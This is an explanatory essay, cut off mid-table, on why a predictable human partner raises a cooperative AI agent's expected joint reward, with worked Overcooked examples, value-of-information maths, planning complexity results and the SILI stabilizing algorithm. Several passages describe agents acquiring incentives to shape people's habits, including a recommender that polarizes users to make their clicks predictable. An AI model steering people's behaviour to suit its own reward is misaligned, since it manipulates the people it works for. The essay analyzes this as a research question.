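# Why a simpler partner raises an agent's expected joint reward, and who gains from it

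## What the claim says

The claim is that an AI agent that shares a reward with a human usually has a higher expected reward when it can predict the human's behavior, because it can then plan and respond with fewer mistakes. Suppose a person and a computer program cook together in a small kitchen and earn points jointly for each soup they deliver. The person switches between filling the pot with onions and fetching plates in an order the program cannot foresee, so the program has to guess. If both go for plates, the pot stays empty, and if both go for onions, a finished soup waits with nobody to serve it. If the person always filled the pot, the program could always fetch the plates.

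The claim is about the agent's expected score. It doesn't cover whether the person also gains or whether the agent should try to change the person's habits, and researchers disagree about both.

### The basic terms

The joint reward is the single score that the agent and human produce together, and which the designers built the agent to maximize. Game theorists call a situation with a shared score a common-payoff game. A partner's mistake in such a game hurts both players, whereas a chess or poker player benefits from an opponent's mistake. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate this with a small game in which the agent aims for a reward of 8, expecting its partner to choose well. The partner chooses badly, and they receive 1, the lowest reward available.

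A joint reward may leave out things the human cares about. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes, a preference the score does not reflect. The agent ignored the cook's moves and added onions to the tomato soup, which made it worthless.

A policy is a rule that specifies which action a player takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. "Fill the pot if it has room, otherwise fetch a plate" is a policy. The best response to a partner's policy is the action or policy that yields the most reward with that partner, such as fetching plates when the partner always fills the pot.

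Many tasks have several good solutions, so partners need a convention. A convention is one of several workable ways to divide or time a task, such as driving on the left or on the right, and it works only if both partners follow it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten identical levers. Two strangers each pick a lever without talking, and they earn 1 point if they pick the same one. Since nothing distinguishes the levers, each can only choose at random, and the expected reward is 0.1. A player who knew the other's choice would earn 1 every time. The shortfall is miscoordination, the loss that arises when partners' actions do not fit together, though each might be sensible alone.

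Hu and colleagues then lower the payoff of one lever to 0.9. Two strangers who each pick at random among the nine better levers earn about 0.11 on average, so they do best to choose the poorer lever, the only one that stands out. They earn 0.1 less than the maximum, but each can predict the other's choice.

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with teammates whom the agent did not train with and cannot program. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, traces the idea to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) list three assumptions behind it: the partners have had no chance to coordinate beforehand, the agent cannot rewrite its teammates' policies, and everyone pursues a common objective, though some may also have other aims. The agent can still influence what its teammates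 do. For example, a soccer player who joins a match with strangers cannot reprogram the striker, but can pass in a way that draws the striker to the left.

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with an unfamiliar partner from the first meeting. Mirsky and colleagues treat it as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players have identical rewards, while Hu and colleagues stress that the agent has no time to adjust the policy it arrives with. The usual obstacle is self-play, training in which an agent practices with copies of itself. As *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes it, self-play agents settle on arbitrary conventions, and two agents from separate training runs fail together because neither has learned the other's conventions. Hu and colleagues come close to the claim when they remark that if designers could accurately predict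 how people will act, coordinating with them would reduce to learning a best response.

### The Overcooked kitchens

Much of the experimental evidence comes from Overcooked, a two-player cooking game that Carroll and colleagues adapted from a commercial video game. The cooks move around a grid. At each time step a cook can walk in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front. The pair puts three onions in a pot, waits 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tips it into a dish and delivers it, and both players receive 20 points. The original experiments scored rounds of 400 steps in five kitchens:

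- Cramped Room is a small shared space in which the cooks easily block each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages places each cook closer to some jobs than to others, so the pair gains by dividing the work accordingly.
- Coordination Ring makes the cooks travel around a loop between two corners, where they collide if they choose opposite directions.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can complete a dish alone.
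- Counter Circuit rewards a method that players do not find at once, which is to pass onions across the counter and save the walk around it.

Later studies use different soup recipes. For example, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) kept the five kitchens in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* but had the cooks make tomato soup.

Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents miscoordinate with human partners in these kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents waited at the top pot for a soup to deliver while the person had started to fill the bottom pot, which the agents never used. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually expected traffic in only one direction. People had no preferred direction, so agent and person kept colliding until the person gave way.

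However, human play does not always follow a recognizable convention. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) examined 5,000 game situations that its agent met while playing Coordination Ring with people, and could assign only 2,349 to a single convention with a probability above 50 percent.

### Three senses of "simpler"

A simpler partner, in the broad sense, is one whose actions are less random, depend on fewer circumstances, or change less from one interaction to the next. A partner can have one of these properties without the others.

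A partner's randomness is how unpredictable its action is in a given situation. A cook who always does the same thing when the pot is full is less random than one who sometimes fetches a plate and sometimes walks away. The standard measure is the conditional entropy H(A|S), the uncertainty about the action A when the situation S is known. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

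Psychologists who study bounded decision-making use the term "policy complexity" for how much a person's actions depend on circumstances. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, measure it by the mutual information between situations and actions, I(A;S) = H(A) − H(A|S). It is highest when each situation leads to a different action, and zero when the person acts with the same probabilities in every situation.

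*Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2021) focuses on how much a partner's strategy changes over time. It defines a partner's strategies in two successive interactions as stable if the distance between them is below a small threshold. Its example of an unstable partner is a volleyball teammate who keeps switching between diving for the ball and standing back.

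Four imaginary cooks show how the senses come apart. Suppose that a kitchen has four equally likely situations and four jobs.

| Cook | Randomness, H(A\|S) | Dependence, I(A;S) | Change between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one job, always | 0 bits | 0 bits | none |
| Follows a rulebook with a different job for each situation | 0 bits | 2 bits | none |
| Rolls a four-sided die to pick a job | 2 bits | 0 bits | none |
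| Does one job all round, then another job in the next round | 0 bits within a round | 0 bits within a round | large |

The rulebook cook never acts at random but attends to everything. The cook with the die ignores the kitchen and is the hardest of the four to work with. The cook who changes jobs between rounds is perfectly regular within each round. This cook resembles a partner that Wang and colleagues describe, who jumps unpredictably among a few familiar strategies.

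Much also depends on what the agent can observe. If it cannot tell which situation the person is responding to, it cannot distinguish the rulebook from the die, since each job comes up a quarter of the time with either.

The tension between low dependence and low randomness also appears in published work. An illustration in *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* compares a 3-bit policy whose actions are concentrated on a few choices with a 1-bit policy whose actions are widely spread. In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) found a similar pattern in software learners that crossed a simulated frozen lake and a cliff edge. A stronger penalty on policy complexity produced policies that depended less on the learner's position. Those policies earned less, and their results varied more between training runs, which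 Wu and Sims attributed to more diffuse choices of action.

People also tend to let their actions depend less on the situation. Lai and Gershman had 200 online participants learn which key to press for each of several images. The participants drifted toward the keys they pressed most often overall, even for images where another key was right, and they did so more under time pressure. A hurried cook might likewise fall back on a favorite job whatever the state of the pot, which would make the cook's policy simpler in one respect but probably make the cook worse at the job.

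Players' behavior can also change over time without changing the joint reward. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) rebuilt Cramped Room and had participants play 20 rounds. The 18 human pairs improved steadily. The 23 people who played with a fixed agent took on a growing share of the deliveries, but their joint reward stayed flat, probably because the agent could do most of the work by itself.

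### Value, incentive and learned behavior

The claim that a simpler partner is worth more to the agent needs the least support. The claim that the agent therefore has an incentive to make the partner simpler needs more, and the prediction that the agent will learn to do so needs the most.

The statement about value only compares partners. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates a robot helping a person who is still learning which of several options gives the highest reward. The team's losses tended to be smaller when the person's choices carried more information (a correlation of −0.82), and people with less random policies tended to be easier to help. The result gives no reason to prefer a person who ignores the rewards when choosing.

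An incentive also requires that the agent can influence the partner. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the difference precisely. A variable has value of control if being able to choose how it behaves would raise the agent's maximum expected reward. There is an instrumental control incentive only if a causal path also runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the reward. In the paper's example of a system that recommends posts, the opinions a user already held have value of control but no control incentive, because recommendations can't change the past, while the opinions the user forms after seeing the posts have both.

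In the kitchen, the agent cannot influence the habits a person brings to the first round, but it may be able to influence their habits by the tenth. Carroll and colleagues saw this kind of influence within single rounds, when people learned which route an inflexible agent kept taking and stayed out of its way. The method of Everitt and colleagues can show that an incentive to influence a person's habits is possible, but not how strong it is. Value of control also covers every change that would raise the reward, including a more skillful partner as well as a simpler one.

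Whether an agent learns to act on an incentive depends on its training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive for a behavior present if the behavior would raise performance, revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick up the behavior more often than chance, and pursued if the learner actually does it. The paper's simplest test resembles the case of the variable partner. A program forecasts two random quantities that both average zero, so the best forecast at any single step is zero. But a forecast above 0.5 for one quantity shrinks the variance of the other at the next step, making it easier to predict. Ordinary training almost never led the program to exploit this. When an outer loop repeatedly replaced the worst learners with copies of the best, large populations often did exploit it, although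 the measure of performance had not changed.

The cooking agents show the opposite possibility. Carroll and colleagues trained one agent with a model of human play that never adapted, and they point out that this agent could not learn to take advantage of people who do adapt. The incentive may have existed with real partners, but the agent could not have discovered it in training.

### Three views of the gain

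One view is that stabilizing a partner is good engineering. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent often cannot learn to model every shift in its partner's strategy. Their algorithm, SILI, rewards a robot for getting its partner to keep to one strategy.

A second view is that the agent should be responsible for adapting to differences among people. Strouse and colleagues therefore train an agent with a pool of partners that differ in convention and skill, and they keep those partners fixed so that the agent has to adapt to them.

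Other writers think the same gain gives an agent an incentive to manage people. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender that uses polarizing posts to make a user click "more predictably", and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has similarly argued that such systems do better when their users are predictable.

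## The calculation for a single decision

The three views disagree about what to do with the gain, but the gain follows from a short calculation. The calculation covers a single decision, in which the human and the agent each choose a job at the same time and receive their points.

### The value of a partner

Suppose the kitchen has two jobs, fetching onions and plating soup. The pair earns 10 points if the agent plates and the human fetches. If they swap jobs, they earn 6, perhaps because the agent is slower at fetching onions. If both choose the same job, they earn nothing.

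| | Human fetches | Human plates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plates | 10 | 0 |
| Agent fetches | 0 | 6 |

Let G(a,h) be the shared payoff when the agent does a and the human does h, and let p(h) be the probability that the human does h. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, start from a similar set-up, in which the agent knows the payoff table and is uncertain only about its partner. If the agent also knows the probabilities, it can compute the expected reward of each of its actions and take the best one. It then earns

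V(p) = max over a of Σ p(h) G(a,h),

where the sum runs over the human's possible actions.

Because there are only two jobs, the probability p that the human fetches fully describes the human's behavior. Plating earns the agent 10p on average and fetching earns it 6(1 − p). If the human tosses a coin, plating earns 5 and fetching earns 3, so the agent plates and V is 5. V is 10 if the human always fetches and 6 if the human always plates. The least valuable partner for the agent is one with p = 0.375, where plating and fetching each earn 3.75.

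As p increases, V falls in a straight line from 6 to 3.75 and then rises in a straight line to 10. Each action's expected reward is linear in p, and the agent takes the action with the higher expected reward, so V is the maximum of two linear functions. A maximum of linear functions is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. De Lara and Gossner (2019) use this fact in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* to show that the value function is convex in any decision problem of this kind, however many actions and possibilities it has.

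A convex function on an interval reaches its highest value at one of the ends. With more than two jobs, the highest value lies at a corner of the set of possible probabilities, where the human does one job with certainty.

The same conclusion follows without geometry. With the coin-tossing human, the agent's 5 is the average of 10 when the human fetches and 0 when the human plates. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so a human who always did the job with the highest payoff would be at least as valuable, even if the agent never changed its own action. For any payoff table and any probabilities, a variable partner can tie with the best fixed partner, for instance when every payoff is the same, but cannot beat it.

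### Where the gain comes from

If the coin-tossing human starts to fetch every time, the agent's expected reward rises from 5 to 10. Part of this gain comes from the agent no longer having to guess, and the rest from the human doing the more valuable job.

To separate the two, suppose that the human keeps tossing the coin but calls out the result before the agent chooses. The agent plates in half the rounds, for 10 points, and fetches in the other half, for 6, so it averages 8. The increase of 3 is the value of perfect information, which is how much more the agent would earn on average if it knew the partner's action before choosing its own. The remaining 2 points come from having the human always fetch, because a round can earn 10 when the human fetches but at most 6 when the human plates.

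The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the general formula, which it credits to the economists Frankel and Kamenica. If M(h) is the highest payoff available when the human does h, the value of perfect information is

VPI(p) = Σ p(h) M(h) − V(p).

Rearranging gives V(p) = Σ p(h) M(h) − VPI(p). The agent's expected reward is what it would earn on average if it always knew the human's choice, minus the expected loss from not knowing. In the kitchen example, an informed agent earns 6 + 4p on average, and the expected loss is the smaller of 10p and 6(1 − p).

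| Chance that the human fetches | Randomness (bits) | Reward if the agent knew | Loss from not knowing | Expected reward, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 37.5% | 0.95 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 9.6 | 0.6 | 9 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The agent can recover the loss from not knowing without the human changing any habits, for example by asking. Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamworks*, calculate the value of a question as the expected cost of the team's plan without the answer minus the expected cost with it. In one example, a teammate is walking toward one of two goals and the agent wants to cover the other. The teammate's route may stay ambiguous for up to five steps. If the agent's routes to the two goals separate at step four, the agent may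 gain from asking at step four or five. If they separate only at step seven, the agent has no reason to ask, because by then it will have seen where the teammate is going.

Partial information can be worthless for the same reason. Suppose the coin-tossing cook glances toward one of the jobs before choosing, and the glance matches the choice 80 percent of the time. After a glance at the onions, the agent plates and expects 8. After a glance at the plates, it fetches and expects 4.8. Its average rises from 5 to 6.4. But if the glance matches the choice only 60 percent of the time, it adds nothing, because after a glance at the plates the cook still fetches with probability 0.4. That is above 0.375, so the agent should plate after either glance.

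De Lara and Gossner prove that, in general, information has positive value only if it sometimes rules out an action that had looked best. They also show that a little information is worth most to an agent undecided between two actions, because it is enough to settle the choice.

Simulations by Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, fit this rule. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, noise sometimes flips a player's chosen action, so an apparent betrayal may be an accident. When the partner responded in kind, an agent that inferred the partner's intentions did better than one that took every action at face value. The advantage shrank in the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Mahadew and Shock say this is because the agent's best action depends less on its partner's intentions in that game.

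### Less variation, lower reward

Convexity guarantees that some fixed behavior is at least as good for the agent as the human's present mixture, but not that every fixed behavior is. With a human who fetches 90 percent of the time, the agent earns 9. If the human switches to plating every time, the randomness falls from 0.47 bits to zero and the reward falls to 6. The agent gains 0.6 from no longer having to guess, but loses 3.6 because the human always does the less valuable job.

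A human who fetches more than 60 percent of the time would lower the expected joint reward by switching to always plating. At exactly 60 percent, the human's choice is almost as random as a coin flip, but the agent's expected reward is still 6 points, the same as with a human who always plates.

Entropy does not reflect the difference because it depends only on the probabilities, not on which action each one belongs to. A human who fetches 90 percent of the time and one who plates 90 percent of the time are equally random, but the agent's expected reward is 9 with the first and 5.4 with the second.

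Reducing the human's variability slightly can also lower the reward, even when eliminating it would raise the reward. If the coin-tossing human begins to favor plating and fetches only 37.5 percent of the time, the randomness falls slightly and the reward drops from 5 to 3.75. If the human always plates, the reward rises to 6. An agent that judged each small change by its immediate effect would therefore never favor the move toward plating, even though always plating earns more than tossing a coin.

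A weaker claim does hold for every starting point. On average, the agent does no worse if the human picks one job at random, with the same probabilities as before, then keeps to it and lets the agent know. The coin-tosser becomes a permanent fetcher half the time and a permanent plater the other half, so the agent averages 8, compared with 5 when it had to guess in every round. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves more generally that spreading out a decision maker's beliefs while keeping their average the same never lowers the expected payoff. For the human who fetches 90 percent of the time, the agent's average rises from 9 to 9.6, but one time in ten the human settles on plating and the agent gets only 6.

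A designer who knows only that a person has become more predictable cannot tell whether the joint reward has gone up. The joint reward also depends on which behavior the person has settled on and how much reward the agent can get given that behavior.

### The threshold for relying on a partner

In the kitchen so far, either of the agent's actions can fail. Many tasks also offer a safe action. Suppose the agent can make a salad alone for 6 points, or start a joint dish that earns 10 if the human turns up and nothing otherwise. If the human turns up with probability p, the agent's expected reward is

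V(p) = max(10p, 6).

The agent should make the salad as long as p is below 0.6. It works alone in that range, so a human who turns up 55 percent of the time is worth no more to it than one who turns up 20 percent of the time. Above 0.6, each additional 10 percentage points in p adds one point to the expected reward.

Advance notice is useful even below the threshold. If the human turns up only 30 percent of the time but says so beforehand, the agent can start the joint dish then and make a salad otherwise, which earns 7.2 points on average. Notice adds the most at the threshold, where it is worth 2.4 points. An unreliable human may therefore raise the joint reward more by sending a message than by working hard to become more dependable.

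Just above the threshold, the joint dish is better on average but often fails. At p = 0.7 the agent expects 7 points and gets nothing in three rounds out of ten. The agent can also lose points here by misjudging the human. If it believes that p is 0.7 when it is really 0.4, it starts the joint dish and earns 4 on average, when the salad would have earned 6. If it believes that p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9, it makes the salad and gives up 3 points on average.

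The threshold depends on the payoffs and on how many partners must join. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) studies a Stag Hunt for groups of language models, in which a successful hunt pays each stag hunter 4, a failed one pays them nothing, and hunting hare always pays 2. With two players who both have to join, the threshold is 0.5. In a group of five that needs everyone, a player should join only if each of the other four joins with a probability of about 0.84, assuming they choose independently. If the hunt needs only three of the five, a probability of about 0.39 is enough.

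Liu and colleagues compared the choices of seven models with cutoff rules of this kind, which used others' public reports to estimate the chance that they would join. The choices matched the rules in 83 to 85 percent of 2,852 decisions, depending on the rule. One small model, Llama-3.1-8b, matched them only about 62 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that this agreement does not show that the models calculate a cutoff, but most of the models became more likely to join as the estimated chance rose past the cutoff.

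### The assumptions

The calculation treats the payoff as shared, so V is the reward of the pair, although G still leaves out any downside of a habit that affects only the human. Convexity does not require a shared payoff, since a chess player also does better against a predictable opponent.

The threshold can also depend on whether the agent maximizes its own reward or the pair's average score. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which each of two agents can either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or give up 0.10 to uncover a hazard in the other's task. If both uncover the hazards and pass on the warnings, each receives a team reward of 0.50. When the partner checks with probability p, checking earns an agent 0.50p − 0.10 on average, so an agent that counts only its own reward should check only if p is at least 0.90. The cutoff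 falls to 0.30 if the agent instead maximizes the pair's average score, which includes what the partner gains from the warning. This lower cutoff assumes that a partner without a warning always chooses the hazard.

The agent must also choose a best response. An agent that always plates earns 5 with the coin-tossing human and nothing with a human who always plates. It does worse with the more predictable human because it doesn't use that predictability. In the study by Carroll and colleagues, the self-play agents that waited at the wrong pot had a similar defect.

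To choose a best response, the agent has to know how the human will behave, and even regular behavior can be hard to learn. Loftin and Oliehoek give an example with two possible partners, neither of whom acts at random. One cooperates as long as the agent always takes its first action, and the other as long as the agent always takes its second. The agent gets a reward of 2 per round while its partner cooperates, but after a single wrong move the partner switches permanently to an action that gives the agent only 1. If the agent doesn't know which partner it has, its best plan is to pick one action by a coin toss and keep to it, for an average reward of 1.5 per round. Loftin and Oliehoek also prove that in some repeated games no learning algorithm can do as well as the best fixed strategy against every adaptive partner, even if the partners all forgive early mistakes.

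Those partners react to what the agent does, whereas the single-decision calculation takes the human's probabilities as given. Mahadew and Shock found that this difference matters when both players adapt. Against a partner with a fixed rule, their intention-inferring agent did better than the simpler agent at all but the highest noise level. When two intention-inferring agents played each other, cooperation fell to 25 percent as the noise rose from 10 to 15 percent, because each began to mistake the other's accidents for hostility.

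The last assumption is that the human's variation does not depend on the state of the task. A cook might fetch onions when the pot is empty and plate the soup when it is ready. If the cook began to fetch onions every time, some would arrive at a full pot, and the pair would no longer earn the 10 points in the table.

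## The case for stabilizing a partner

In the calculation for a single decision, the agent already knows the human's probabilities and can work out a best response without effort. In a long task, the agent has to learn how the human behaves and then plan around it, and a steady partner makes both easier. Stabilizing a partner means acting so that the partner keeps the same strategy across interactions. The engineering case for doing so rests largely on this easier learning and planning, which is a benefit even when all of the partner's possible strategies are equally good.

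### Planning with a fixed partner

Computer scientists usually model a task for one agent as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent sees the state of the task, such as where the cooks are standing and what the pots contain, and chooses an action. The state and action determine the expected reward and the probability of each possible next state.

A human who follows a known, fixed policy fits into this model as part of the kitchen. Let T(s′|s,a,h) be the probability that state s leads to state s′ when the agent does a and the human does h, and let π(h|s) be the probability that the human does h in state s. From the agent's side, the probability of reaching s′ is

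P(s′|s,a) = Σ π(h|s) T(s′|s,a,h),

where the sum runs over the human's actions. The expected reward is an average of the same kind. The human no longer appears as a separate player, and the agent can find its best policy by working backward from the last step. In each state it picks the action with the highest total of immediate reward and expected later reward, which it has already computed for the following step.

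The human may still act at random. The cook who rolls a four-sided die also gives the agent an ordinary MDP as long as the odds never change, although the agent will earn less than with a cook it can predict. The model breaks when the policy itself changes. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating another player as part of the environment is exact while that player's policy stays fixed, and fails when the player is also learning.

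If the partner's policy is not fixed in advance, a planner has to design policies for both players, who may see different things and be unable to talk. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. Solving an MDP is only P-complete, a result they credit to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987).

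P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows as a polynomial of the problem's size. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if finding them takes longer. A NEXP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NEXP. Since P and NEXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time method can solve every decentralized problem. Bernstein and colleagues expect any method to need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

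A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose two agents each see one of two signals before each of four actions, and each action is a choice between two options. A policy must specify an action for each of the 30 sequences of signals an agent might have seen, so each agent has about a billion possible policies, and there are more than a billion billion pairs. In an MDP, a policy needs only one action for each state and time step.

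The proof uses a tiling puzzle. Each agent sees a random position on a grid and names a tile for it, without knowing the other agent's position. They lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid pattern. To be sure of never losing a point, both must follow the same valid pattern for the entire grid, which can have exponentially more squares than the game has states.

| Planning problem | Model | Complexity |
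|---|---|---|
| Respond to a known, fixed partner in a visible state | MDP | P-complete |
| Respond when part of the state is hidden | Partially observable MDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Design policies for two agents with private observations | Decentralized partially observable MDP | NEXP-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers doubt that its hardest problems can be solved in polynomial time. An agent faces a problem of this kind if a fixed partner responds to something the agent cannot see.

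The comparison between NEXP and P overstates how much easier a steady partner makes many real tasks, because it concerns the worst case. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies classes of decentralized problems whose difficulty lies between the two, including some solvable in polynomial time. The NEXP result also doesn't apply when players share all their information. In Overcooked, both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so a planner who controlled both would have an ordinary MDP over pairs of actions. The cooks instead have the same difficulty as the players with the ten levers, because several pairs of actions may be equally good and, as Garrido-Merchán notes, the MDP does not determine which of them each player will pick.

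The easier problem is also less ambitious than the harder one, since the goal is to find the best policy with this particular partner rather than the best pair of policies. In Counter Circuit, a person who always carries onions the long way around is easy to plan for, but the pair will never benefit from passing onions across the counter.

### Finding the right convention

Even when planning is easy, the agent has to discover what its partner is doing. Suppose a task has four equally good conventions and the partner picks one at random. In each round the agent tries a convention and learns only whether it matched. If it never repeats a failed guess, it is equally likely to fail zero, one, two or three times before finding the right convention, for an average of 1.5 failures.

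Each time the partner draws a new convention, the pair again loses an average of 1.5 matches. If the partner redraws every 3 rounds and the agent knows the schedule, the pair averages 1.5 matches per 3 rounds, a match rate of 50 percent. If the partner redraws every 30 rounds, the pair averages 28.5 matches per 30 rounds, or 95 percent. In general, the match rate is 1 − 1.5/k for a partner who redraws every k rounds, as long as k is at least 3.

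| Rounds between redraws | Average failures before the next redraw | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 85% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 95% |

If the partner keeps each convention for at least four rounds, the agent doesn't need to know the schedule. It always finds a match before the next redraw, so if it fails after a match, it knows the partner has changed.

All of the gain in this example comes from persistence, because the partner is perfectly regular within each stretch and no convention is worth more than another. Over 30 rounds, the partner who redraws once gives the pair 13.5 more matches than the partner who redraws every 3 rounds. An agent that could turn the changeable partner into the steady one should do so if the effort loses the pair fewer than 13.5 matches.

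The gain depends on how quickly the agent learns. If a failed round also revealed which convention the partner was using, the agent would fail at most once per redraw, and 0.75 times on average. The match rate would then be 75 percent with a redraw every 3 rounds and 97.5 percent with a redraw every 30. The steady partner would still produce a higher match rate, but the gain would be half as large.

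### Partners who react to the agent

In the four-convention example, the partner redraws by chance and nothing the agent does can offend or encourage it. Real partners react, which makes trial and error riskier. The two unforgiving partners described by Loftin and Oliehoek play a game with these payoffs:

| | Partner plays b1 | Partner plays b2 | Partner plays b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays a1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
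| Agent plays a2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One partner starts with b1 and the other with b2. Either partner switches permanently to b3 after a single mismatch, a behavior game theorists call a grim-trigger strategy. The agent therefore can't search for the right convention by trial and error.

Loftin and Oliehoek then ask whether an agent can learn with more forgiving partners. They call a partner flexible if the agent can judge any fixed strategy by trying it for a limited time, whatever has happened before. Each fixed strategy e must have a long-run average payoff μ, and after any history, the average payoff from playing e for s rounds must differ from μ by at most c/s^r in expectation. The constants c and r must be the same for every history, so an agent that plays e for long enough gets a reliable estimate of μ. An algorithm that de Farias and Megiddo published in 2003 can learn to do as well with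 a flexible partner as the best fixed strategy it considers.

However, some ordinary learners are not flexible. Under one standard rule, fictitious play, a player responds to the actions the other player has chosen most often in the past. If the agent has played a1 for 1,000 rounds of the game above, a partner who follows this rule will keep playing b1 until a2 has become the more common action. The agent has to play a2 for more than 1,000 rounds, earning nothing, before the partner switches, and the wait grows with the number of rounds the agent has already played a1.

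Loftin and Oliehoek therefore define a weaker condition, open-endedness. With an open-ended partner, as with a flexible one, each fixed strategy earns the same long-run payoff regardless of the history, but the agent may have to wait arbitrarily long for it. Every flexible partner is open-ended. A partner who uses fictitious play in a common-payoff game is also open-ended, but may not be flexible.

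The impossibility theorem concerns open-ended partners. Take a game with N actions, where N is at least 3, in which the players earn 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise. For every learning algorithm there is an open-ended partner with whom the algorithm falls short of the best fixed action by an average of at least

½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

per round, where δ can be as small as one likes. With four actions the guaranteed shortfall is close to 0.125, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

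The proof constructs a different partner for each algorithm. If the algorithm eventually settles on one action, the partner acts at random until the algorithm has almost certainly settled, then cooperates only on an action that the algorithm was unlikely to settle on. If the algorithm never stops experimenting, the partner predicts how long the algorithm will stay with its current action and starts to match that action only after that time, so the algorithm keeps giving up too soon. Combining the two arguments covers algorithms that might do either.

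The theorem shows that no learning algorithm is guaranteed to succeed with every open-ended partner. It does not show how well an algorithm does with typical people, who do not design their behavior around the algorithm's weaknesses. Some of the partners in the proof may also be impossible to program, because working out when the algorithm will change its action could take forever. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm could succeed with every computable partner of this kind.

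They suggest assuming instead that a partner adapts only when there is a reason to. A partner who is certain that the agent will always play a1 has no reason to use a grim trigger, since always playing b1 is simpler and earns just as much. A partner who is unsure whether the agent will play a1 or a2 does have a reason to adapt.

The result gives the engineering view some support. An agent can learn to work with a partner who settles down within a limited time, but it may not be able to learn to work with one who adapts without limit. However, to stabilize an unfamiliar partner, the agent first has to learn how that partner reacts, and the theorem shows that this kind of learning can fail. The agent could instead commit to one action permanently and let the partner adjust, as when it leads a teammate who always best-responds. With an open-ended partner, this secures the long-run payoff of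 the chosen action, but the agent can't be sure that it has chosen the best one.

### How SILI works

Wang and colleagues apply the engineering view in SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent). They assume that the partner keeps one strategy throughout an interaction and may change it before the next, depending on what the agent did. They call the strategy latent because the agent never sees it directly. In the driving task, for example, the strategy is the lane that the other driver plans to merge into.

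The agent first predicts the partner's next strategy using a neural network called the encoder, which turns the states, actions and rewards the agent recorded in the last interaction into a short code representing that strategy. A second network, the decoder, uses the code to predict the states and rewards of the next interaction. Training adjusts both networks to make these predictions more accurate, without access to the partner's true strategies, so the code comes to carry whatever information about the partner affects the agent's results.

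The stability reward is the negative of the distance between the codes for successive interactions. In most of the experiments, the encoder sorted strategies into separate categories, and the reward was 0 if the category stayed the same and −1 if it changed. Wang and colleagues found that this version gave a more consistent signal than a continuous measure of distance.

Finally, the agent learns to maximize a weighted total,

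total reward = (1 − β) × task reward + β × stability reward.

The weight β runs from 0, where only the task counts, to 1, where only stability counts. Wang and colleagues used 0.5. The agent maximizes the weighted total of the two over many interactions, so it can accept a worse result now to keep the partner steady later.

Suppose that a direct route to the goal gives a task reward of −0.4 but leads the partner to change strategy, while a detour gives −0.8 and keeps the partner's strategy the same. With β at 0.5, the direct route scores −0.7 and the detour −0.4, so the agent takes the detour. With β at 0.2, the direct route scores −0.52 and the detour −0.64, so the agent takes the direct route unless the later benefits of a steady partner outweigh the detour's lower score.

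Wang and colleagues varied β, the weight on stability, in one of their tasks. The agent learned to stabilize its partner when β was at least 0.4, and it earned the most task reward when β was between about 0.4 and 0.8. Above that range, it concentrated on stability and neglected the task.

### Results with scripted partners

The experiments covered seven simulated tasks, four of them variants of a game in which the agent tries to get close to a partner hidden on a circle.

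| Task | The agent's job | How the agent can keep the partner's strategy fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Circle (3 Goals), Circle (8 Goals), Circle (Continuous) | Get close to the hidden partner | End the interaction outside the circle |
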